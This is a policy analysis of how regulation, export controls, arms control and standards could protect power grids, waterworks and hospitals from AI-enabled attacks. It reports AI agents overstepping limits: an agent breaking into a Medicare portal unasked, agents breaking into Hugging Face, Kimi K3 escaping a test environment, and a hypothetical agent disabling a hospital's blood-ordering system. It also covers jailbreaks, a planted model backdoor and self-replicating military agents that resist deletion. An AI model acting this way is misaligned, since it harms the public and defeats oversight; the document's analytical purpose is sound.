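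Their central worry still applies to infrastructure. A European grid operator that wants AI to check its software now has to consider whether an American model will still be available next month. It could download a Chinese model that nobody can switch off. But no developer would be monitoring that model for misuse, and the operator would have to find and fix the model's weaknesses itself.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

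During the talks, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite. No developer can promise such safeguards. AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, and Anthropic had said at the launch of Fable 5 that perfect resistance was probably impossible. If some jailbreaks are inevitable, a government needs a way to tell serious ones from trivial ones, and none existed in June 2026.

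Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. That system rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10, and security teams use it to decide what to patch first. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
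|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It significantly speeds up even an expert |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow set of tasks | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

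By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two criteria. An official who believed it unlocked the full abilities of Mythos would score it high on both. By scoring it, both sides would have seen that they disagreed about capability gain, though this would not have settled the disagreement. They could have tested capability gain by giving the same tasks to other models. Anthropic ran such a comparison but reported the results only after the shutdown.

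The draft is voluntary, and the companies writing it also sell the models it would rate, or access to them, so they have a reason to prefer low scores. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. But its example is a jailbreak that is already causing devastating damage to power grids or banks, and a grid operator would want the fix earlier.

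A scale is also useful only if people report what they find. Anthropic now runs a programme through which anyone can submit a possible cyber jailbreak of Fable 5, and a team will monitor important reporting channels around the clock. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises the programme's openness but notes that it pays nothing for reports and covers only hacking, and that most other laboratories exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. The scale also would not apply to a case like the Medicare break-in, where OpenAI's agent crossed the boundary without anyone tricking it.

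Commerce could still use the scale. Anthropic wrote that governments have no agreed standard for when to act, and the department could supply one by publishing the score above which it would consider sending an is-informed letter. CAISI could do the scoring, so that developers would not grade their own products. Scoring would take longer than the 90 minutes Anthropic says it was given, but officials had known about Amazon's finding since the day before.

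## Agreements between states: the UN norms and the US–China channel

The Commerce Department was able to force two American models offline in June 2026, but it cannot do the same to a model that a foreign government trains for itself. Restraining a government requires an agreement with it or pressure on it. Two agreements bear directly on infrastructure. In 2015 UN members adopted a norm against damaging each other's critical infrastructure by cyber means. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to discuss AI risks and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. Neither agreement is legally binding or provides for inspections.

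### The promise of 2015

In July 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Under one norm, a state should not violate its obligations under international law by conducting or knowingly supporting cyber activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or impairs its service to the public. Under others, states should protect their own infrastructure and respond to appropriate requests for help from a country under attack.

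The norms are voluntary and meant for peacetime. In war, the law of armed conflict applies, and it can allow an attack on a power station that supports the enemy's forces, provided the expected civilian harm is not excessive. A government that plans to cut a rival's power only during an invasion can therefore accept the norms without changing its plans.

On 23 December 2015 the UN General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the experts' report. The same day, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. A Russian expert had helped negotiate the norm, yet American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. UN members, including Russia, reaffirmed the norms by consensus in 2021 and again in July 2025, but reaffirming them evidently commits a government to very little.

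The 2025 text came from a working group open to all UN members. According to *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder*, the group's final report notes that language models and other generative AI have made malicious cyber activity easier. Delegations also agreed that securing AI systems and their training data is important. The European Union and several developing countries wanted to prioritize AI threats, but the United States and Israel opposed going into detail, which they considered outside the mandate of the group and its successor.

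That successor, the Global Mechanism, took over the talks in 2026. It is permanent, so members no longer have to negotiate a new forum every few years. But it also works by consensus, so a single objection like the American one can keep AI out of its agreed texts.

The same article argues that states don't need new norms for AI, because the existing ones concern behaviour and intent. This works well when a state orders an AI system to open another country's circuit breakers, since the norm covers the damage whatever tool causes it, but badly when an agent acts unasked. If OpenAI's agent had shut down an Australian hospital instead of reading files on the Medicare portal, no state would have intended the damage, and the norm would not have applied. The norm on requests for help would have been more useful, because Australia could have cited it when asking the US government to get answers from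 OpenAI.

No one is responsible for enforcing these agreements. UN member states could take a serious breach to the Security Council, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto its decisions.

### Volt Typhoon and dormant access

In February 2024, security agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published a warning about Volt Typhoon, a group of hackers that they say works for the Chinese state. The group had broken into the office networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. It mostly used stolen passwords and the administrative tools already on the network, so its activity looked like that of ordinary staff. At one victim, a small public power and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, the security company Dragos found that intruders had been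 inside for more than 300 days and had looked for data on how the utility laid out and ran its grid.

The agencies concluded with high confidence that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt operational technology in a crisis or war. They based this partly on its choice of targets, since waterworks hold little information useful for espionage. China denies involvement. Its national computer-virus centre claimed in 2024 that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware gang and that American agencies had invented the link to Beijing. The agencies' technical evidence of the intrusions is much stronger than the case for this account, though they have kept some of the intelligence behind the attribution secret. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, and that the Americans present took this as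 an indirect admission.

Even if the agencies are right, the intrusions probably did not break the 2015 norm as written. The norm concerns damage and impairment, and nobody in Littleton lost power or water. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* places reconnaissance and espionage in a grey area until they cross a threshold such as interfering with critical infrastructure. The norm's reference to international law makes a breach even harder to establish, because no treaty clearly prohibits spying. Governments also disagree on whether breaking into a foreign network violates sovereignty. France says it can, while Britain does not recognise a specific rule to that effect.

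The argument on the other side is that a spy achieves his purpose by copying a utility's customer records, while access kept for sabotage is useful only for causing the damage the norm is meant to prevent. But the norm does not mention preparation. A state could try to argue that dormant access is a threat of force, which the UN Charter prohibits, but a threat normally has to be communicated to its target, and Volt Typhoon tried to stay hidden.

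The United States has its own reasons not to press for a wider reading of the norm that covers dormant access. The New York Times reported in 2019 that American military hackers had placed code inside Russia's power grid, and the wider reading would cover that too.

AI could make this gap in the norm more serious. Maintaining covert access to one utility takes skilled people a lot of time, and even a large state has a limited number of them. Groups linked to China have already used language models for reconnaissance on US government networks, according to the same article. If AI agents could do this work at hundreds of small utilities at once, a state could hold far more infrastructure at risk and still claim to have honoured the norm.

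### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The second agreement grew out of President Trump's meetings with President Xi Jinping in 2026. The two discussed AI in Beijing in May, and in July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported plans for the first AI dialogue between the two countries under Trump. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. According to War on the Rocks (2026), American officials proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

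Trump and Xi endorsed the idea in Washington later that month. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and a separate "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese release, reproduced in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), lists the same two measures, along with an agreement between the two armed forces to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

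The two governments described the channel's purpose differently. War on the Rocks quotes a Chinese statement that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and that AI must stay under human control. The American account mentions only the channel and an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was not looking to share its lead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

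By mid-November the channel was still not working. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reports that communication had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. That may be enough while Bessent and He are both in office and reachable, but handling an incident at 3 a.m. would require staff on duty in both capitals and an agreed way to confirm that a message is genuine.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that officials would use the talks to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and to share methods for testing advanced systems. The main result he described afterwards concerned weapons. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that the leaders agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that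 Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* notes that the Chinese account also promised more cooperation on AI, when Washington had not yet published its own account.

The Shenzhen understanding is vague. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*), and they still have to decide what counts as a major military action. Asked what minimal safeguards on AI would mean, Trump said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). If a cyberattack on a power grid counts as a major military action, the understanding rules out letting an AI system launch one by itself,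 but it does nothing for utilities if the phrase covers only missiles and troops.

### What would trigger a warning

Experts interviewed by VOA suggested different thresholds for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and wants both leaders to be told quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

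A break-in like the one at the Medicare portal would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. Triolo's lower threshold would give the victim more warning, but it might produce so many messages that officials stopped reading them carefully. Chan's would reserve the channel for emergencies, but the hospital might have been without its computers for hours before a message was sent.

Suppose an American company's AI agent gets out of a test and into the control network of a Chinese water utility. The company has to notice and tell the US government. An official then has to decide whether to tell Beijing, which would reveal what the agent can do and where the Chinese network is weak. If told, Chinese officials have to decide whether to believe the intrusion was an accident, since a state caught preparing an attack would also have reason to call it one.

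The first of these steps is the weakest. Triolo told VOA that both governments would need domestic rules requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents before the governments could tell each other about them. The United States has no such federal rule, and California's SB 53 covers only much more serious events. A hotline between governments could not have shortened OpenAI's delay in reporting the Medicare break-in, because neither government knew about it.

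### Why analysts don't call it arms control

War on the Rocks concludes that the dialogue and channel are confidence-building measures. They do not limit either country's AI or change the balance of power, and they include no verification or enforcement. The White House also seems to distinguish the dialogue from arms control. Its fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), lists the AI dialogue separately from Trump's call for arms control talks with Russia and China.

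The Cold War gives some reason to think such measures are worthwhile. Washington used its hotline to Moscow during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987 the two governments agreed to set up permanent centres to exchange messages about nuclear risks, and in 2013 they extended this work to cyber crises. President Obama used the link in October 2016 to warn President Putin about interference in the American election. The warning got through, but it is hard to tell whether it changed what Russia did.

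These measures are also easy to abandon. Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European transparency agreement, in 2023. War on the Rocks adds that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official who criticised the secrecy of the federal AI framework, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US–China relations allow. He still sees value in the dialogue as a confidence-building measure, according to VOA.

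The channel would benefit utilities mainly in a crisis. If an escaped American AI agent caused a blackout in a Chinese city, a quick and credible explanation might prevent retaliation against American power companies. That benefit is real even if the chance of needing it is small. But the channel does not make utilities harder to break into, and nobody would expect Beijing to use it to disclose another hacking campaign like Volt Typhoon.

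### Ten countries and the San Francisco Declaration

Four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the State Department announced that the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates had signed the San Francisco Declaration, which sets up a shared security framework for AI supply chains. All ten take part in Pax Silica, an American initiative to make technology supply chains less dependent on countries that could use them to exert pressure.

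According to VOA's report on the signing, the declaration covers sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. The signatories promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology, including the materials and knowledge used to produce it. The critical infrastructure includes the ports, transport, communications, energy and computer networks on which AI supply chains rely. The signatories therefore treat protecting a power grid and keeping AI technology away from rivals as parts of one task.

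This combination has practical advantages. A Japanese chip factory needs both a secure grid and protected trade secrets, and partners that trust each other can share details of an intrusion that the United States would never send to China. But the declaration starts from what AI companies need, so it clearly covers a port that ships chipmaking equipment but probably not a rural hospital or a waterworks for 1,000 people, even though lives depend on them.

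The declaration also complicated the talks with China. Asked about it, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI. The new American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day Trump met Xi. So the United States was asking China to share information about dangerous AI while organising other countries to deny it the technology. Governments have done both before. Washington restricted exports to the Soviet Union throughout the years of nuclear arms control. But Chinese officials will suspect that any American question about their models is an attempt to find out how far behind they are.

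In *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation*, the law professor Ashley Deeks (2023) argued that rules for AI in national security would develop as rules for hostile cyber operations had. She thought global agreement would be very difficult without an international crisis, and expected most of the work to happen inside countries and among close allies. She expected states to rely on measures such as sanctions, espionage and prosecution against rivals. The San Francisco Declaration fits her forecast well, and so does the US–China channel, since it sets no rules.

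### Counting missiles and counting models

Arms control between enemies depends on each side being able to catch the other cheating. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors checked for cheating under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside and carried only one. Inspectors measured the neutrons coming from a missile, which revealed the arrangement of its warheads, so nobody had to open it. Both sides could accept the result because any trained expert could check the measurement.

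Nobody has an equivalent for AI. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, explain that researchers are trying to read a model's inner workings but cannot yet produce results that all experts would accept as proof. Even a perfect test of one model would leave several problems unsolved.

The most basic obstacle to verifying a ban on an AI model is that the model can be copied. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the 1987 treaty while inspectors watched, and those missiles could not be used again. A government could delete a banned model in front of inspectors and still keep a hidden copy on a disk.

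The second difficulty is dual use. A nuclear missile has few peaceful purposes, but the AI model an army runs to find an enemy's weak points may be the same one a power company runs to find its own. Inspectors would have to judge what the army intended to do with the model. Wassenaar member states struggled with this problem when they tried to write export controls that separated intrusion tools from ordinary security research.

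Because these weapons depend on secrecy, inspection weakens even an honest state. An army can let an inspector count its missiles without losing them, but if it reveals a software flaw that it plans to exploit, the other side can fix the flaw. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, give this as one of the main reasons a ban on such weapons would be hard to verify.

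Finally, a state that finds a violation has to show who committed it. This is harder for a cyberattack than for a missile launch, which satellites can locate. Volt Typhoon routed its traffic through hijacked routers in American homes and small offices, and China still denied involvement more than two years after the agencies' warning. AI may make attribution harder if agents can imitate another group's methods, though an agent's mistake could also reveal its owner.

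These difficulties are most serious for finished models. Training a new frontier model still takes a large data centre. Such a run could use 32,000 H100 chips, which alone would draw about 22 megawatts, and inspectors could find and count the chips. States could therefore check a limit on training much more easily than a limit on use. An attack with a finished model can cost less than $200, as in AISI's hardest test, and takes too little computing to detect by satellite.

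### Military agents that run by themselves

Fully autonomous systems that plan and carry out cyber operations are among the most alarming weapons a treaty might cover. Dubber and Lazar, two philosophers at the Australian National University, call them military AI cyber agents. In 2025, they knew of no public evidence that a state had deployed one, but they argued that most of the necessary abilities already existed separately. The weakest was the ability to make operational decisions without a person. AISI's later tests suggest that this weakness is less reassuring than it seemed, though the tests had no human defenders.

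They think states will build these agents for use against electricity, fuel and water, because threatening widespread disruption is a powerful way to coerce other states. A small country that couldn't afford nuclear weapons could still afford software that acts as a "cyber dead hand", retaliating if an enemy destroyed its government or cut the country off from the internet. Fear of falling behind would push states to deploy the agents before testing them properly.

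The worst case is an agent that escapes its owner's control. It could copy itself to computers in many countries, spread parts of its model among them, and replace copies that defenders deleted. Dubber and Lazar concede that slow connections between distant machines would seriously limit such an agent, but think a well-funded state could solve this engineering problem within a few years. That may be too confident, because the computers in a typical waterworks cannot run a frontier model, and large data centres with suitable chips have staff who would probably notice the missing capacity. A smaller model would spread more easily but be less dangerous. Even so, the WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017, which were simple programs that could not adapt, caused more than $14 billion in damage.

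Dubber and Lazar reject a ban as the main answer. They argue that offensive cyber tools are cheap, their use is easy to deny, and code spreads more easily than uranium. After a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the NSA, criminals soon had them. A ban would also have the least effect on the governments and gangs most willing to take risks, and it might make defenders complacent.

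They propose three kinds of measure instead:

- Governments should avoid leaking powerful hacking tools and should never give such agents to proxy groups, while researchers should consider the risks before publishing models that can carry out attacks from start to finish.
- Researchers and operators should develop defences against agents in particular, such as software that spots odd behaviour in a control network, decoy systems that trap an intruder, and ways of feeding an agent corrupted data.
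- Operators should divide their networks into separate parts, keep manual overrides, and maintain backups that need no computer at all.

Operators can do most of this without a foreign government's consent, which is a big advantage when diplomacy is slow. The third proposal largely repeats CISA's advice in CI Fortify, which the smallest utilities lack the staff to follow. The ban on giving agents to proxies is more interesting for diplomats. Each government could adopt it alone, and rivals could also promise it to each other, since a state that gives a criminal gang such an agent puts its own networks at risk too.

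The complacency argument is the least convincing part of the case against a ban, because armies kept their gas masks after the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. The argument about secret programmes is much stronger, because the Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons, which has no inspections, and then ran a huge covert programme for years.

### Is arms control worth pursuing anyway?

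Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the nuclear comparison is a mistake. The system against nuclear proliferation works because a group of states controls essential materials, and in their view AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers move them, Chinese companies are learning to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. The benefits also differ, because even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while a slightly better AI model improves it only a little.

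Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on standards organisations and existing agreements, such as those that govern civil aviation, telecommunications and the sea. This makes sense for most uses of AI, including a forecasting tool in a control room, but it offers little protection against a military hacking unit, which does not buy certified products and would ignore the standards anyway. Their point about uranium applies more to stopping the spread of AI than to restraining its use. Most states cannot make nuclear weapons, but many countries that could easily make chemical weapons have accepted a binding ban on them.

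Fujimoto and Benz, who defend arms control, argue that even enemies have a common interest in avoiding some outcomes, and point out that agreements have eliminated whole classes of nuclear weapons. They admit that negotiators are not ready for AI, that private companies lead its development, that progress is faster than diplomacy, and that the time for a treaty "may not be now". They conclude that AI researchers should help to invent the missing verification methods and that governments should begin with confidence-building measures. Horowitz and Kahn themselves proposed such measures for military AI in 2020, so the two pairs disagree more about what these measures can lead to than about whether to begin with them.

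*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, another article on AI Frontiers, argues more optimistically that the United States and China could verify a slowdown without futuristic technology if they gave auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. With access to staff, logs and chips, auditors could probably tell whether a company was training a forbidden model. Persuading either government to admit them would be difficult, since Trump does not want to "open it up". The auditors would also miss an army unit that adapted an open-weight model on its own machines, the case that worries Dubber and Lazar.

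A more modest agreement on AI could begin with what rivals can observe, such as very large training runs, and leave the rest to promises. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took a similar approach to nuclear testing in 1963, when they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Testing continued underground for decades, but the ban still greatly reduced radioactive fallout.

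The understanding reached in Shenzhen is at present one of those promises. The two governments could make it more useful without inspections by stating that an attack on power, water or hospitals counts as a major military action and therefore requires a human decision. No one could verify that a person had approved an attack, but a government that had made this promise would find it harder to blame an AI system for it afterward.

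## Four scenarios tested against the four tracks

Governments have mostly used the four tracks on different problems, so their records are hard to compare. For example, the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline within hours, but nobody has tried that power against a gang attacking a waterworks. A fairer comparison tests every track against the same four scenarios: a criminal attack with a downloaded model, a bad decision by a utility's own AI tool, a state that hides in a rival's grid, and an AI agent that leaves a developer's test environment. For each scenario, it helps to know who could have prevented the harm, which track can influence that actor, and how soon.

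### Criminals with a downloaded model

Suppose a gang downloads an open-weight model and has it search the internet for pump controllers. It finds one at a utility that serves 2,500 people, logs in with the default password, and locks the staff out until the town pays.

Most of this has already happened without AI. In November 2023 attackers took over a controller at a water booster station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. According to Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, a personal newsletter that draws on official records, the controller was on the open internet with its original password, and the staff took it offline and ran the station by hand. AI makes such controllers easier to find. SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure* reports that on 19 August 2026 five US agencies warned that unnamed attackers were using AI against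 Siemens controllers in sectors such as water and energy.

The utility could have prevented the harm most easily, by changing the password. But the EPA failed to impose cybersecurity checks in 2023, and the 2018 law on risk assessments doesn't apply to a system this small. Congress could pass a new law, but that would probably take years. Standards and advice are available today, though there is no penalty for ignoring them. John Watters has a commercial interest because he runs the security company iCounter, but he was right to tell SC Media that small utilities need money, shared detection tools and regional help more than another advisory.

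The model's developer could also have made the attack harder, but only before it published the weights.

### Why open-weight models are a problem for every track

A developer can cut off an attacker who uses its model through its own service, but not a gang that runs its own copy, because there is no account to ban. The intruder who targeted a Mexican water utility used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models through the companies' services, and OpenAI says it has banned the accounts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*.

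It can also remove the model's safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that users can do this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further. Some models have few safeguards to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI.

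AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The open-weight models were also cheaper. A long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's older Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

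Regulators can therefore act on the model only before its release. Tech Policy Press argues that the US government's risk review should also cover open-weight models, but calls a ban a terrible idea. That seems right, because a review is most valuable before an irreversible step. But an American review would not bind the Chinese developers of many leading open models. Export controls have a similar limit, and Just Security adds that controlling open models does little about misuse at home.

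China's government has authority over those developers and has begun to use it. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export-control list. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the draft would restrict core technology for models that have at least 2 trillion parameters and were trained on "important data", and for models that rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance. A ministry spokesperson cited the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure. The list is not yet final, but exporters had to start registering immediately, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

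Some Chinese developers have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models and that Alibaba released its latest flagship without the weights. The draft may not be the reason. Z.ai had reviewed GLM-5.3 for security before publishing it in August, two months before the draft, and Alibaba may want to charge for its best model. The draft also exempts open-source technology that is already public, so it would not restrict the models that criminals have now.

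Limiting models might not be enough. David Mussington, a former senior CISA official, argues in HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* that much of the danger comes from the "harness", the software that divides an attack into tasks and assigns them to several copies of a model. He says researchers used a good harness and a middling open-weight model to find ten unknown flaws in Google Chrome. In spring 2026, he thought AI was still largely unable to attack industrial controls, and proposed that governments move to active defence once a model completed four of seven steps in a realistic attack on them. Mythos Preview passed that mark on AISI's industrial range by May. If open-weight models kept trailing by the lag AISI reports, they would pass it before the end of the year, though AISI warns that they may not repeat the latest jumps.

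Defenders need open-weight models too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, but their safeguards misclassified the work as hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A strict ban on them would have removed that option, and criminals would still have had the copies they already held.

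### A bad dispatch decision in a heat wave

Suppose that during a heat wave, a power company lets an AI tool handle dispatch, which means deciding which power stations run and how much each produces. The tool's training data includes few nights this hot, so it predicts that demand will fall after sunset and leaves two gas plants switched off. Demand stays high, and the company has to cut power to 80,000 homes. Some elderly people die in flats without air conditioning.

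The supplier could have tested the tool on extreme heat, and the company could have had an engineer check its plan. NERC requires grid operators to hold reserves against the sudden loss of a large power station, which would limit the damage, but its cyber standards don't address the quality of the tool's advice. In Europe, the AI Act's high-risk duties start in December 2027 and might cover a tool that controls power stations directly, but probably not one that only forecasts demand. FERC could order a new standard on dispatch tools, which could be ready within a year or two, given that NERC produced its data-centre standards in about nine months.

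Until then, the company can use the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners, which directly addresses unreliable AI advice. Arms control is irrelevant here, and export controls could make things worse. A foreign power company that had built its tool on Fable 5 would have lost the tool within hours on 12 June 2026, regardless of weather conditions.

The company could avoid that danger by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but then it would have to supply the safeguards itself. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Nvidia advise checking a model's cryptographic signature, which confirms that the file is the one the developer published. It also describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a Chinese open-weight model that made it leak passwords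 and other credentials when triggered. A similar backdoor in a dispatch tool could make sabotage look like a bad forecast.

### Dormant access in a rival's grid

Suppose a state sends AI agents into the networks of 300 power companies and keeps the access for use in a future war. Only that state could have prevented the attempt, but the companies could find and remove the agents.

Arms control is the only track that addresses the state directly. Two leaders could quickly agree to leave each other's grids alone, but neither could check that the other had complied. The 2015 UN norm doesn't clearly cover access that has caused no damage. Export controls may delay a rival's next model but don't remove the ones it already has.

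American regulators can make the larger power companies look for intruders, but NERC's network-monitoring standard doesn't apply until October 2028. Attackers may be hard to spot even then. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* reports that, according to the August advisory on Siemens controllers, attackers used AI to build tools that imitate legitimate monitoring software. The agencies that issued the advisory think the attackers were studying the controllers to prepare for later disruption. A company that has already set up the network zones described in ISA/IEC 62443 can at least make it harder for an intruder in one substation to reach the others.

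### An agent that leaves its test

Suppose something like the Medicare case happened to a more critical target. A developer gives an agent a harmless research task in an internal test. The agent looks for data in a hospital's network, changes a setting to get in, and disables the system that orders blood for surgery.

The developer could have prevented the harm by cutting the test off from the internet or monitoring the agent's connections. Australia plans a law in 2027, but its known provisions deal mainly with reporting, tests and penalties. California's SB 53 would apply only to a far larger disaster. The minimum standards promised under the September accord have the earliest date, 31 January 2027. The accord is unenforceable, so it belongs with the voluntary standards here, even though no standards body wrote it.

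Export controls don't fit because a company that tests its own model on its own American servers generally exports nothing. The channel between Washington and Beijing could carry a warning if the hospital were Chinese, but only after the harm had begun.

Rules for a few developers also don't cover some of the people who run agents. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, broke out of a test environment at AISI, though it did not try to breach other companies' websites. Anyone who downloads a capable open-weight model can run a similar test less carefully than AISI did.

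### The results in one table

The first column lists the people who could have prevented the harm. The other four give the most relevant case or rule for each track.

| Scenario | Regulators | Export controls | Arms control | Standards and voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded model against a waterworks (utility; developer before release) | EPA attempt failed in 2023; no date for a replacement | US control on weights exempted open models; Chinese draft exempts what is already public | Criminals sign no agreements; states may ask each other for help under the 2015 norms | Advice available now; small utilities lack staff |
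| Bad dispatch in a heat wave (supplier; power company) | EU duties from December 2027, for some tools | No useful reach; the June 2026 order shows they can remove a tool | No reach | Guidance since December 2025; NIST profile unfinished |
| Dormant access in a grid (attacking state; power company) | US network monitoring from October 2028, for larger companies | November 2026 chip rule may delay future models | 2015 norm addresses the state but not clearly its preparations | ISA/IEC 62443 zones available now |
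| Agent leaves a test (developer) | Australian bill planned for 2027; SB 53 too narrow | The 2026 orders covered foreign access and chips, not internal tests | US–China channel could carry a warning; not working by mid-November | Accord's minimum standards due January 2027 |

In all four scenarios, regulators have authority over someone who can help reduce the risk, but the rule that fits best is not yet in effect. Voluntary measures are mostly available sooner, but they depend on recipients having the will and the staff to act on them.

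### An illustration with invented numbers

The choice between tracks also depends on how much harm each scenario will cause. **Every number in this illustration is invented.** Suppose that AI threatens infrastructure with 100 units of expected loss over ten years, and that each track, if a government used it seriously, would prevent the following shares of the loss in each scenario:

| | Waterworks | Heat wave | Dormant access | Escaped agent |
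|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | 30% | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| Export controls | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Arms control | 0% | 0% | 40% | 10% |
| Standards | 20% | 40% | 10% | 20% |

The total for a track is the sum, over the four scenarios, of

loss in the scenario × share prevented

If the waterworks scenario accounts for 40 units, the heat wave for 30, dormant access for 10 and the escaped agent for 20, regulators would prevent 12 + 9 + 2 + 8 = 31 units. The next table shows the results for every track under this division and two others, in each of which one scenario accounts for 70 units and the other three for 10 each.

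| Units prevented | Mixed (40, 30, 10, 20) | Mostly heat wave | Mostly dormant access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | **31** | 30 | 24 |
| Export controls | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Arms control | 6 | 5 | **29** |
| Standards | 25 | **33** | 15 |

Each division puts a different track first, although the shares stay the same. So someone who wants standards bodies to lead probably assumes that most of the harm will come from honest mistakes, and someone who puts arms control first must expect most of it to come from states.

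Supporters of arms control must also believe that rivals would extend the 2015 norm to dormant access and mostly keep their word. The 40% in the first table depends on this assumption. If the true share were below about 33%, regulators would come first even in the last column. A third looks optimistic, given how governments have treated the norm so far.

Export controls come last in all three columns, which their supporters would dispute. To lead in the third column, they would have to prevent more than 40% of the loss from dormant access. However, the table undervalues them because it leaves out the time they might give operators to carry out the measures on other tracks.

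Past incidents don't settle how to divide the 100 units. Hammer writes that no cyberattack has blacked out the American grid or delivered contaminated water to an American tap, and that every confirmed incident at a US water plant, pipeline or power facility began with a basic lapse, such as a shared password. That record is a reason to give more weight to the waterworks scenario, but it would look the same if a state were saving its access for a war.

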